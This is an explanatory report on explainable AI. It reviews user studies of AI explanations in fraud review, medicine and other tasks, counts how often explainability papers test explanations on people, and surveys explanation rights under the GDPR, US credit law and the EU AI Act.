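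The risk score saved the analysts almost 30 seconds per decision. Adding explanations reduced that saving and did not significantly change accuracy or lost revenue. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the most lost revenue. These differences could be due to chance, but they show that which method looks best can depend on the measure used.

Analysts said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% with LIME. They rated the random and irrelevant explanations lower, so they could tell something was wrong with them, but they decided about as well with them as with the real ones. With only three analysts, the researchers had to randomize the payments instead of the analysts. They also ran the explanation conditions one after another, so practice may account for some of the differences in speed.

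*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) gave clinicians advice from AI models, some of which were systematically biased by design, whereas in *How can I choose an explainer?* and its successor nobody knew in advance which scores an explanation should expose as wrong. The Hospitalist, a medical trade publication, reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in the 2023 study. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half of the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the AI had relied on.

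For the biased models, these explanations pointed to parts of the image unrelated to the illness. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the advice.

The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. Showing clinicians the model's fault through explanations therefore recovered at most about two of the eleven points lost, and the researchers concluded that the explanations did little to reduce overreliance.

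The testers in Adebayo's study of dog classifiers had done somewhat better with maps that highlighted misleading backgrounds. But they were deciding whether to sell a model, and a bad reason counts against a model even when its answer is right. A clinician, however, has to judge the patient. A map that highlights bone density shows that the AI's reason is bad, but the patient may still have pneumonia.

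Results were similar in a study of 35 neurosurgeons, which the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates as having a low risk of bias. The surgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The same review describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps highly for trust and understandability, but such a survey cannot show whether the maps improved diagnoses.

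### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It put the results on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

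On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 but trailed the better of the person and the AI by 0.23. Explanations made no significant difference to either figure. It mattered much more who was better at the task alone. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the team trailed it by 0.54. One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design and an AI of the same accuracy:

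| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognizing when to override the AI. If so, an explanation can't easily make up for a lack of that skill. They recommend that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. That recommendation goes a little further than their evidence, because an average effect of zero can include some explanations that help and others that harm. They note that they had too few studies to test whether the effect of explanations depends on the type of AI.

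Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, and used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 26, 2026, the analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, so better AI has not yet closed the gap.

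This time, explanations were associated with a significantly larger gain over people working alone. This is the broadest recent evidence in their favor, but outperforming people alone is easier than outperforming the better of the person and the AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues do not report a similar link for that comparison. The explanations in the invented example would also produce a gain over people alone, while making people miss more errors. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory because experiments that include explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

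### When checking is easier than doing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the many disappointing results to how people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. Reading an argument about a logic question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so such an explanation gives people little reason to check. On their account, explanations should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation makes checking much easier.

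"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" reports five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance, meaning how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance, and an exploratory analysis found that accuracy also rose.

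The format of the explanation mattered too. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same path but were tedious to follow and no better than no explanation. When the highlighting turned blue after the path crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. Raising the payment for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as the theory predicts.

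These studies show that overreliance is not inevitable, but a maze is an unusually favorable case because anyone who sees the explanation's path go through a wall knows that the AI is wrong. A SHAP score or a heatmap cannot prove that a payment is fraudulent or that a patient has pneumonia. The argument therefore supports explanations containing evidence that people can check quickly much more than it supports feature attribution.

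Many of the negative results, including those on apartments, meals and reviews, come from laypeople on artificial tasks, which is another common objection. *AutoAnalysis* found that crowd workers tended to gain less from AI than other participants did. But the maze studies also used laypeople on artificial tasks. Explanations did not clearly help the fraud analysts, clinicians and neurosurgeons either, and they were professionals, although the clinicians were answering an online survey and not treating patients.

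Beating the AI alone may also be the wrong standard where law or ethics requires a person to decide, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. The relevant comparison is then between advice with and without an explanation. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in the studies of reviews, fraud and brain scans, but it raised accuracy by six points in the study of meals.

Helping people with the task may be more promising than explaining the model. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes experiments on a simplified version of matching research papers with suitable reviewers. Participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods made worse decisions than those who saw only the model's scores, though most found the highlights helpful. Chen and Talwalkar's group then designed a method that highlighted similar passages in the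 two documents being matched, whether or not the model had used them. People did better with these highlights than with the scores alone or the standard explanations. The group has not yet tested the method on the people who assign reviewers for real conferences.

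## Why machine learning and human-computer interaction researchers test explanations differently

Experiments in which professionals make decisions with an AI's help, like the ones with fraud analysts and clinicians, are rare in explainable AI. Most papers that propose an explanation method do not test it on people. Three literature reviews put the share that do at 0.7%, 11% and 22%.

### Counting the user studies

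The lowest figure comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that works for the US Defense Department. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic papers and preprints, and narrowed the results as follows.

| Papers that remained | Number | Share |
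|---|---|---|
| Title or abstract contains a term such as "explainable AI" | 18,254 | 100% |
| Title or abstract also contains a phrase such as "user evaluation" | 253 | 1.39% |
| On topic | 237 | 1.30% |
| Tested the explanations on people | 128 | 0.70% |

Three people scored each of the 253 papers by hand. They excluded 16 papers as off topic, including philosophical arguments, and found that another 109 reported no test with people. Some of those 109 claimed that their method was explainable by design, and others only compared their method's output with labels that people had supplied earlier. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that she had expected 30% or 40% of papers to pass.

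The 0.7% rate is surprisingly low largely because of how the second search was worded. The search required "human", "user" or "end-user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", but "study" and "participant" were not among those words. It would have missed an abstract announcing "a user study with 200 participants", although "user study" is the field's usual name for such a test. Suh and colleagues did not read the 18,001 papers that the search excluded, so 0.7% is a minimum. They argue that even if the true rate were ten times higher, it would be only 7%.

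Other reviews suggest that 128 papers with user studies in a decade is a large undercount for the whole literature. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) included "user study" and "participant" among its search terms and found 97 such papers at nine conferences over about five years. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek et al., 2025) analyzed 607.

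Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at a narrower group, papers from six recent meetings of the three main machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). They searched abstracts for words such as "interpretable", then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the 617 papers mainly about explainability and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. According to the model's answers, 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 17% proposed a new metric for explanations and 11% reported a user study.

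The researchers checked 25 of the model's roughly 12,000 answers by hand, about one for each of the 20 questions, and agreed with 22 of them (88%). Because the sample is so small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. An error rate of 12% would not change the finding that most papers propose new methods, but it could badly distort a figure as low as 11%. However, whether a paper reports a user study is easier to judge than most of the other questions. The model also recorded only what papers claimed, so the 56% includes faithfulness tests of any quality.

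The highest figure comes from a manual review of papers, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022). Nauta, Trienes and colleagues searched titles at 12 AI and data science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 606 results. After they removed workshop papers and tutorials, 494 remained, of which 361 were relevant and 312 introduced a method. A third of the 312 offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. About 58% evaluated their explanations quantitatively, and 22% tested them on people. Fewer than a quarter of those tests used subject experts, or about 5% of the 312 papers. The reviewers did not read appendices, so they may have missed some user studies.

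| Papers counted | What the sample includes | Share with a test on people |
|---|---|---|
| 18,254 | Anything in Scopus with an explainability term in its title or abstract, including work that uses explanations for scientific discovery | 0.7%, counting only abstracts with certain phrases |
| 617 | Explainability papers at three machine learning conferences, about a fifth of them on mechanistic interpretability | 11% |
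| 312 | New methods at 12 conferences, including ones on computer vision, language and web search | 22% |

The gap between 11% and 22% need not mean that user studies have become rarer. Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to papers from a 2025 computer vision conference and a 2025 language conference, and found user studies in 19% and 20%. Nauta's sample included earlier meetings of both conferences. A reasonable estimate for AI conferences is therefore between one paper in ten and one in five. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite work indicating that user studies are more common at HCI conferences, but nobody has measured those conferences in the same way, so the size of the difference is unknown.

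### What the existing user studies are worth

A user study doesn't guarantee useful evidence. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers could not be reproduced from what they reported, did not discuss their limitations, and used participants and tasks unlike real users and their tasks. Most also lacked a baseline or a *placebo explanation*, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the decision. Researchers can use a placebo to test whether an explanation's content is responsible for any benefit, as in the fraud experiment, which used randomly chosen features.

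Suh's team saw similar problems in the 128 papers it reviewed. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many used college students to test systems meant for pilots or doctors. Some only asked, "Do you think this is explainable?", while others compared the new explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) also found studies that omitted participants' ages or their familiarity with AI.

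The choice of comparison can determine a study's result in advance. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, complain that most studies are simple surveys comparing the researchers' own explanation with no explanation. Rong and colleagues have the opposite worry, that a study comparing explanations only with each other will always find a best one, even if none of them helps.

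In the user studies from Rong's 97 papers, explanations usually made people feel that they understood the model better. Results were mixed for how well people actually understood it, and about half the studies that compared trust with and without explanations found that explanations increased trust. A researcher who measures only how well people feel they understand is therefore likely to get a positive result. All 97 papers included a user study, so they can't be used to estimate how common such studies are.

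### The charge that researchers build for themselves

In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued that AI researchers, including the three of them, were building explanations for researchers rather than for the intended users. The warning in their subtitle about "inmates running the asylum" borrows a phrase from Alan Cooper, who had blamed bad software on programmers designing for their own tastes.

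Miller and colleagues based their claim on the reading list of a 2017 workshop, which others in the field had compiled. Of 17 papers on the topic, three were reviews or position papers with nothing to test. Four of the remaining 14 reported experiments with people, a higher rate than Nauta found. Only one of the 17 based its algorithm on a model of explanation from the social sciences. Suh and colleagues later misreported these results, writing that none of the papers on the list had included empirical testing. Miller and colleagues described their survey as only illustrative. They also gave LIME's inventors a score of zero for use of social science, though the inventors had run several experiments with people.

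Most of their argument concerns what psychologists and philosophers had learned about the explanations people want. According to this research, someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened *rather than something else*. If someone wonders why Mr. Jones opened a window instead of turning on the air conditioner, "because he was hot" is a poor answer, since being hot would explain either choice. People also expect one or two causes instead of a complete list, and tend to pick out causes that were abnormal or under someone's control. They treat an explanation as part of a conversation and expect it to be relevant and no longer than necessary.

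A chart of 30 SHAP values does badly by these standards because it lists every feature and, as in the loan example, doesn't explain why the answer was no instead of yes.

People also judge explanations more by their usefulness, simplicity and fit with existing beliefs than by how likely they are to be true. Miller and colleagues suggest building these preferences into explainable AI, partly because a simpler explanation may do more to establish trust. This is the weakest part of their advice, because they also report that people disproportionately prefer simple explanations to more probable ones. A designer who optimized for that preference without checking faithfulness could produce explanations that are convincing but false. Miller and colleagues do not ask for experiments in every paper, and they accept less demanding substitutes for methods at an early stage.

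Researchers' descriptions of their own projects make it easier to judge whether they build for themselves. The 34 people in Moshkovitz's survey had all used post-hoc methods and could choose more than one answer.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Who was the audience? | Machine learning researchers and practitioners 61.8%, experts in other fields 50.0%, non-experts 29.4% |
| What was the goal? | Finding patterns in data 58.8%, increasing trust 58.8%, debugging 52.9%, complying with regulations 8.8% |
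| How did you check that explanations were correct? | Comparison with expert knowledge 44.1%, sanity checks 38.2%, a metric 35.3%, a user study 11.8% |
| What was difficult? | Checking the quality of explanations 44.1%, understanding the results or explaining them to end users 44.1% |

Respondents most often intended their explanations for people like themselves, but half had experts in other fields in mind, so Miller's charge is somewhat overstated. Fifteen of the 34 reported trouble getting their explanations across to outsiders, while only four had run a user study. Three respondents (8.8%) named regulation. About 71% worked at universities, so the survey is weak evidence about banks or hospitals that have to answer to a regulator.

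### Cost, reviewers and training

Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, without offering data, that machine learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive. Chen and Talwalkar also describe their own user studies as time-consuming. But HCI researchers have to pay participants too, so price alone can't explain why the fields differ. Price better explains who takes part. Rong and colleagues mention one study with 14 medical professionals and another with five radiologists, while some studies of laypeople had more than 1,000 participants.

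Speed probably matters more, because small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, and a researcher adjusting those settings needs a score within minutes. The experiments on decisions compared a handful of finished designs, so researchers could wait a few weeks for results.

Reviewers' expectations are another plausible cause. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) argues that publishing culture in AI discourages large user studies of existing methods, especially when the methods fail, because such papers contain no new method. This is consistent with the finding that 77% of papers propose a new method. It explains less well why so few of those papers include a user study, since adding one would not make the method less new. None of these reviews tested the idea directly by comparing acceptance rates for similar papers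 with and without user studies.

A lack of training in psychology seems to affect the quality of studies more than their number. The 97 papers that Rong and colleagues reviewed all included tests with people, but they cited LIME, SHAP and similar methods often and research on cognition rarely. Knowing the arguments for testing also seems to have little effect on how often researchers test. Of the 253 papers that Suh's team scored, 11 cited Miller and colleagues, and six of those 11 tested their explanations on people, about the same proportion as in the rest.

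Access to the right participants is evidently a problem well beyond machine learning. When the team presented its results at the main HCI conference, researchers in medicine, privacy and security described similar gaps in their fields. A specialist in disability studies said that developers often test tools for blind people on sighted people wearing blindfolds.

### Describing the model or helping the person

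Researchers also disagree about what an explanation is supposed to do, and they would still test explanations differently even if user studies were free and reviewers favored them. Some think an explanation must describe the model, while others think it must help a person. People's opinions are poor evidence for the first goal, because people don't know what the model computes, but no calculation on the model alone can show that an explanation helps someone. This disagreement best explains why, in Moshkovitz's count, claims to have tested faithfulness were five times as common as user studies.

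Nauta and colleagues collect the objections to user studies. People may mark down a faithful explanation because it doesn't match their expectations, as with the network that recognized cows by the grass. They also tend to favor simple explanations. Other critics point out that results are rarely replicable, that crowd workers are often badly paid, and that testing too early can lead researchers to abandon a promising idea. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) consider user studies indispensable but describe their findings as chaotic and hard to compare, partly because researchers reuse questionable procedures.

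The objection about expectations is decisive against testing an explanation by asking people whether it looks right. It is much weaker against experiments in which people make decisions with a known correct answer, such as whether a payment was fraudulent, because a misleading explanation can make those decisions measurably worse even if it looks sensible.

In defense of testing explanations with people, Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal, which the sender can't assume anyone has received and understood. They also respond to the complaint that participants are biased and unrepresentative by arguing that standard machine learning datasets, which people collected and labeled, have the same flaws, and researchers use them anyway. That is a fair reply about bias, but it doesn't excuse studies that ask only for opinions. Automatic measures aren't wholly objective either, as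 the disagreements between the deletion and insertion measures showed.

This dispute rests on a testable assumption that more faithful explanations give people a better understanding. Earlier comparisons of methods for images found no clear link, but the methods also differed in appearance and complexity. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore varied only faithfulness. They invented a classifier that sorted line charts into two classes according to one stretch of the line, so they knew what a correct explanation would highlight. Each of 200 people saw highlights that overlapped this stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more.

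People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% faithfulness than at 100%, but 55% was no worse than 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So large losses of faithfulness harm understanding, but a slight improvement in a method's score may make no difference to readers. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well misidentified the pattern the AI had used. The study relied on artificial data and a prediction test, and Buçinca's experiments showed that such tests can give different results from real decisions.

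Baer and colleagues also asked participants to rate the explanations and their own understanding. In an exploratory analysis, these ratings correlated with how well participants predicted only in the group given fully correct explanations. Opinion surveys may therefore be least reliable when an explanation is unfaithful, and a team that runs only a survey cannot detect the problem.

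## Regulators and people affected by decisions: explanations shaped by law

The law helped popularize counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed a decision, although few researchers build explanations to comply with regulations. A few computer scientists had worked on the idea earlier, but it became popular after 2017, when three researchers proposed it as a response to the EU's new data protection law. They intended it for people affected by decisions, such as loan applicants, who have little use for feature attributions.

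### The dispute over a right to explanation

Articles 13 to 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, require a company that makes automated decisions about people to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. When such a decision is allowed, the affected person can usually contest it, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. A right "to obtain an explanation" appears in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble. Recitals guide courts in interpreting a law but are not binding like its articles.

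Legal scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to explanation. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued that it did, because information is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their rights. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that the GDPR contains no binding right of this kind. The EU's data protection regulators advised companies to find simple ways to convey the criteria behind a decision, without necessarily disclosing the algorithm. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) complained in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this left a lot of doubt about what companies had to provide.

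Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to give explanations whether or not the law required them. They saw that companies would resist revealing trade secrets, and that most people could do little with a description of a network's millions of parameters. Machine learning researchers had mainly been explaining models to programmers and other researchers. Wachter and colleagues started instead from three things an affected person might want to do: understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result.

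### One refusal, three purposes

Suppose a lender approves a loan when

2 × income − 3 × debt ≥ 40

with both amounts in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 15 scores 70 − 45 = 25, so the lender refuses. The applicant needs 15 more points. Each extra thousand of income adds 2 points, so 7.5 more income would be enough. Each thousand of debt costs 3 points, so 5 less debt would also be enough. The lender could therefore write: "If your debt had been $10,000 instead of $15,000, you would have received the loan."

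This sentence helps the applicant understand the refusal without seeing the formula, and it may give them grounds to contest the decision. If the applicant owes only $9,000, the lender's record is wrong and the mistake caused the refusal, since the correct score is 70 − 27 = 43. If the record is right, the applicant knows that paying off $5,000 would lead to approval, provided the lender keeps the same rule and nothing else changes. A Shapley value for debt would not give the applicant the $5,000 figure.

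However, an applicant who thinks three points per thousand is too harsh a penalty for debt cannot learn from the sentence why the lender chose that rule.

### How distance decides the answer

With a complex model, nobody can read the necessary changes off a formula, so Wachter and colleagues search for them. Training a model means holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's weights. Their method holds the weights fixed and adjusts the person's data, looking for the x′ that solves

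min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is the altered data, f(x′) is the model's score for that altered data, and y′ is the score the applicant needs. The first term penalizes missing that score, and d penalizes moving far from the real data. In practice, the method raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to y′.

Everything then depends on d. As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues suggest

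d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ, summed over the features k

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between people's values for a feature and the median value. If five applicants earn 20, 30, 35, 45 and 90, the median is 35, the gaps are 15, 5, 0, 10 and 55, and the MAD is 10. Dividing by it makes a change count for less when people differ widely on that feature. Adding up absolute changes, instead of squaring them, also tends to leave most features untouched.

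Three reasonable distances give the refused applicant three different answers:

| Distance | Closest change that wins approval |
|---|---|
| Total change in thousands of dollars | Debt 5 lower |
| Straight-line distance | Income 2.3 higher and debt 3.5 lower |
| Total change divided by MAD (10 for income, 4 for debt) | Income 7.5 higher |

In the last row, dividing each change by its MAD gives 7.5 / 10 = 0.75 for income and 5 / 4 = 1.25 for debt. If other applicants' debts varied more, with a MAD of 10, the debt figure would fall to 0.5 and the advice would switch from income to debt, even though the applicant's own finances were the same.

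Wachter and colleagues found similar effects in a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance exam score. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, they asked what changes would produce an average prediction. Straight-line distance in raw units gave a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale, and an exam score of 20.6. The MAD-based distance left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

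For the two Black students in the same demonstration, the MAD-based counterfactuals raised the exam score and changed race to white. Students cannot change their race, but these counterfactuals are evidence that the model's prediction depends on it, which could support a legal challenge. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the model's predictions are independent of race, since the white students' counterfactuals left it unchanged and came from the same model.

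A change can also be possible in itself but unrealistic for a particular person. Suppose the applicant takes a second job that pays the extra $7,500 but has to borrow $2,000 for a car to get there. The score is then 85 − 51 = 34, and the lender refuses again. The method misses this because it treats features as independent. Wachter and colleagues defend this assumption partly by arguing that errors in a person's records are often independent. That argument is sensible when the purpose is to contest a decision, but much less convincing when it is to change one's circumstances. They also recommend giving people several counterfactuals and considering which features a person can change.

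### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant is entitled to an *adverse-action notice* giving the specific, principal reasons. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The lender in the example could give "excessive obligations in relation to income" as a reason, but would not have to add that $5,000 less debt would have changed the outcome. Such a notice can reveal a mistake or an unlawful reason, but it is less useful for planning a second application.

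Under the official commentary on Regulation B, lenders can choose the principal reasons in several ways. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants. The refused applicant has 70 points for income and −45 for debt. If people who just passed average 80 and −40, the applicant falls short by 10 on income and 5 on debt, so income is the main reason. If all applicants average 74 and −28, the shortfalls are 4 and 17, so debt is the main reason. As with counterfactuals, the lender's choice of comparison can change which reason the applicant is given.

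A lender that uses machine learning may be unable to identify the reasons for its own decisions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer lending, stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. In a second circular (2023), the bureau stated that lenders could not tick a reason on its sample form if none of the listed reasons was accurate and specific.

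Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page dates the withdrawal of the first to May 12, 2025, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the second. According to the law firm Steptoe, many of the documents withdrawn that month interpreted the credit act or Regulation B, and the bureau withdrew another statement on the act in January 2026.

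Withdrawing guidance does not repeal the act or the regulation, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) advises companies that federal and state enforcement, supervision and private lawsuits will continue to set expectations. But an applicant who receives a vague notice from a lender that uses a black-box model can no longer cite a current CFPB circular on exactly that situation.

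### The customer refused a €10 phone contract

The dispute over the GDPR reached the EU's highest court through an Austrian woman identified in court papers as CK. A mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. She struggled to find out why, according to the full judgment in case C-203/22, available from the legal database BAILII.

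The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment of CK. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more. In October 2019, a federal court found that this explanation was not enough for her to understand her score. CK went to court again after the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had complied, although it had provided nothing further.

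The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court had reason to want a check because the information CK had received showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the actual profiling had led to her being refused a €10 contract.

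The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on February 27, 2025 that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, according to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. A company that claims a trade secret must show the protected information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot set a general rule against access to trade secrets.

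The ruling gives counterfactuals a legal role, as Wachter and colleagues had hoped, but contradicts their view that the GDPR contained no binding right. However, a single counterfactual probably wouldn't satisfy the ruling, because it requires an account of the data that went into the decision, including data that the counterfactual does not change. "With $5,000 less debt, you would have received the loan" leaves out the applicant's income, as well as their postal code if the lender used it.

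*The Right to Explanation*, a 2025 law article, still treats the existence of a true right to explanation under the GDPR as contested. It describes Articles 13 to 15 as mainly granting information about the process, not a detailed explanation. After the ruling in C-203/22, it is hard to deny that people have some right to an explanation of fully automated decisions with serious effects. How much detail they can demand remains open, especially when a trade secret is involved.

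### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets separate duties to explain for two audiences. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for *deployers*, the organizations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Deployers include a bank that buys a credit-scoring system, but not the bank's customers.

Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other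 EU law doesn't already grant the right, so it will probably matter most for decisions that are not fully automated, such as when a loan officer reads a score and then decides.

In July 2026, the EU postponed much of the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes this to delays in technical standards and the need for more guidance. The two articles now apply from different dates.

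| Article | Who must explain to whom | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider to deployer | December 2, 2027, for uses listed in Annex III |
| 86 | Deployer to affected person | August 2, 2026, under the Act's general rule |

The second date is uncertain. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the amended schedule, which postpones the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. If a person asked a bank for an explanation under Article 86 today, the bank could dispute whether the right exists yet.

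Many systems may also remain exempt for longer. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, applies the Act to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. A private lender could therefore keep an older scoring model outside most of the Act by not redesigning it, though the GDPR would still apply.

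Even for the systems it covers, the Act does not specify what form an explanation must take. The Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center notes in a manual for Austria's social affairs ministry that Article 86 contains no detailed instructions for companies.

### What the law tests and what researchers measure

Researchers have mostly judged counterfactual methods by two measures, which they can compute without involving an applicant, a lawyer or a regulator. *Closeness* is the distance between the real and altered data, and *sparsity* is how few features the explanation changes.

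A counterfactual's closeness and sparsity do not show that it meets the legal requirements. US law requires the specific reasons that led to the refusal. The Court of Justice requires that people be able to understand which data a company used and how, and to challenge the result. If the lender has recorded the applicant's debt incorrectly, a counterfactual based on that record can score perfectly on closeness and sparsity, but it helps only if the applicant notices the error. A short explanation can even conflict with the law by omitting data that the applicant has a right to know about.

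The two measures would still be useful if they predicted what people understand. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) looked for evidence of this in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, a survey of 117 papers covering 100 distinct methods. User studies appeared in 36 of the papers, but only 25 (21%) tested the specific method they proposed, roughly the same rate as Nauta found for explainable AI in general. Only seven compared one method with another, so a company choosing between methods would have had almost no evidence to use. The share of papers with user studies was also falling as the field grew.

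Keane and colleagues knew of no user study that confirmed any distance measure as a good stand-in for how close two cases seem to people. A house with 2.312 rooms is very close to one with two rooms, but advice to build 0.312 of a room is useless. Researchers also disagreed about sparsity. Some aimed to change only one or two features, while others accepted 8 to 30 changes. In the first direct tests, by one group at the University of Ulm, people rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than those with one. Ratings can be misleading, but these cast doubt on the assumption that fewer changes are always better.

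Most existing user studies found counterfactuals more useful than no explanation, and people sometimes preferred them to other kinds of explanation. Some studies also found that counterfactuals took more effort and did not always outperform the alternatives. As Keane and colleagues point out, the claim that counterfactuals comply with the GDPR depends on people being able to understand them, and nobody had shown that well enough.

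### When the explainer would rather not be challenged

A user study can test whether loan applicants understand an explanation, but not whether a lender will choose an honest one. Bordt and colleagues distinguish *cooperative* settings, such as debugging, from *adversarial* ones, such as a loan refusal, where the recipient may use the explanation against whoever gave it. They argue that post-hoc explanations fail in adversarial settings, even if they work well in cooperative ones.

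They argue that an explanation justifies trust, supports a complaint or improves the next application only if it is true. But a complex model generally has no single true reason for its output. Each explanation method rests on its own assumptions about what it means for a feature to contribute, and the lender chooses the method, its settings and often the group of people to compare the applicant with. The lender can also change the explanations by training a slightly different model. It can therefore pick whichever explanation is hardest to contest, and an outsider would have trouble detecting this.

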